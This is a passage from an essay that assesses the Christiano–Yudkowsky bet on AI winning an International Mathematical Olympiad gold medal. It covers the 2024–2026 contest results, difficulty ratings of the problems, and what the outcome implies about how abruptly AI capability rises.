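Christiano's 4% forecast fared better. In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so his rule picked problem 3. AlphaProof failed on problem 3 but solved problem 6, which almost no contestants solved. Epoch AI found its solution to problem 6 uninteresting. A human would build up general facts about the function, whereas AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly in a long case-by-case analysis. Christiano's exception was sensible because it excluded a problem that a machine could solve this way.

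In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 6. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved it. Christiano was right about the outcome he considered least likely, and for much the reason he gave, but he won nothing because nobody had taken the other side.

AI solved even the hardest problem at the next contest, but too late for the bet. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced that their AI scored 100% on that year's Olympiad, which includes whichever problem the bet's rule would pick as the hardest. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026).

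### How much the gold revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 contest happened to be a poor test. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem in 2025 | Field | Difficulty | Solved by both companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
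| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google had announced that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30. The five problems that the new models solved were all easier than these, and the sixth was much harder. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not show how far the new models had advanced within that range.

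The proofs also contained few surprises. On problem 1, a person can notice that one line must cover a side of a triangle, remove that line, and reduce the problem to a small case. The models reached the same step through paragraphs of algebra. On problem 3, they took much the same obvious route as people do. But Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, because each model submitted five complete proofs, with one attempt at each, in a form that a computer can't check automatically.

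This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet covered progress since 2021. Somebody who had watched AI reach silver and then solve harder problems on other contests had little reason to be surprised, but most of that earlier progress was faster than Christiano had expected. Even close observers had underestimated the new models. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Models then solved problem 3, which turned out to be unusually easy for its position.

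Luck affected the medal as well. One more point in 2024 would have produced a gold-level score, though not within the time limit, and a second hard problem in 2025 might have kept that year's models from reaching gold. So although Yudkowsky won his bit fairly under the agreed rules, the evidence that he was the better judge of mathematical progress is somewhat weaker than one bit.

The gold medal shows that Christiano misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It doesn't show that the improvement came in a jump, so it isn't clear support for an abrupt takeoff. The best announced scores were 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and a perfect 42 in 2026, a gain of one problem a year. These scores came from different systems on contests of different difficulty, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't look like a sudden leap either. Christiano's theory also allows for rapid catching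 up when money and effort enter a neglected field. Theorem proving was neglected in 2021, and by 2025 some of the world's richest companies were competing at it.

Speed still matters, because smooth progress can be too fast to allow a four-year doubling of output. Evidence of faster progress can therefore make an abrupt takeoff in Christiano's sense more likely without being evidence of discontinuities in Grace's sense.

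This explains why Christiano promised to raise his estimate even though the bet could not test his main arguments. A rise of 20 percentage points still seems generous for a result in school mathematics, because skill at contest problems may be weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to run factories or do research unaided. But because he had stated the figure in advance, he could not easily dismiss the result afterwards.

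Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, also slightly favoured Yudkowsky's view. Adding it to the Olympiad result would count much of the same evidence twice, because anyone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics was likely to do badly on both questions. Neither result is much evidence of how fast AI improves at work where nobody can check the answer.
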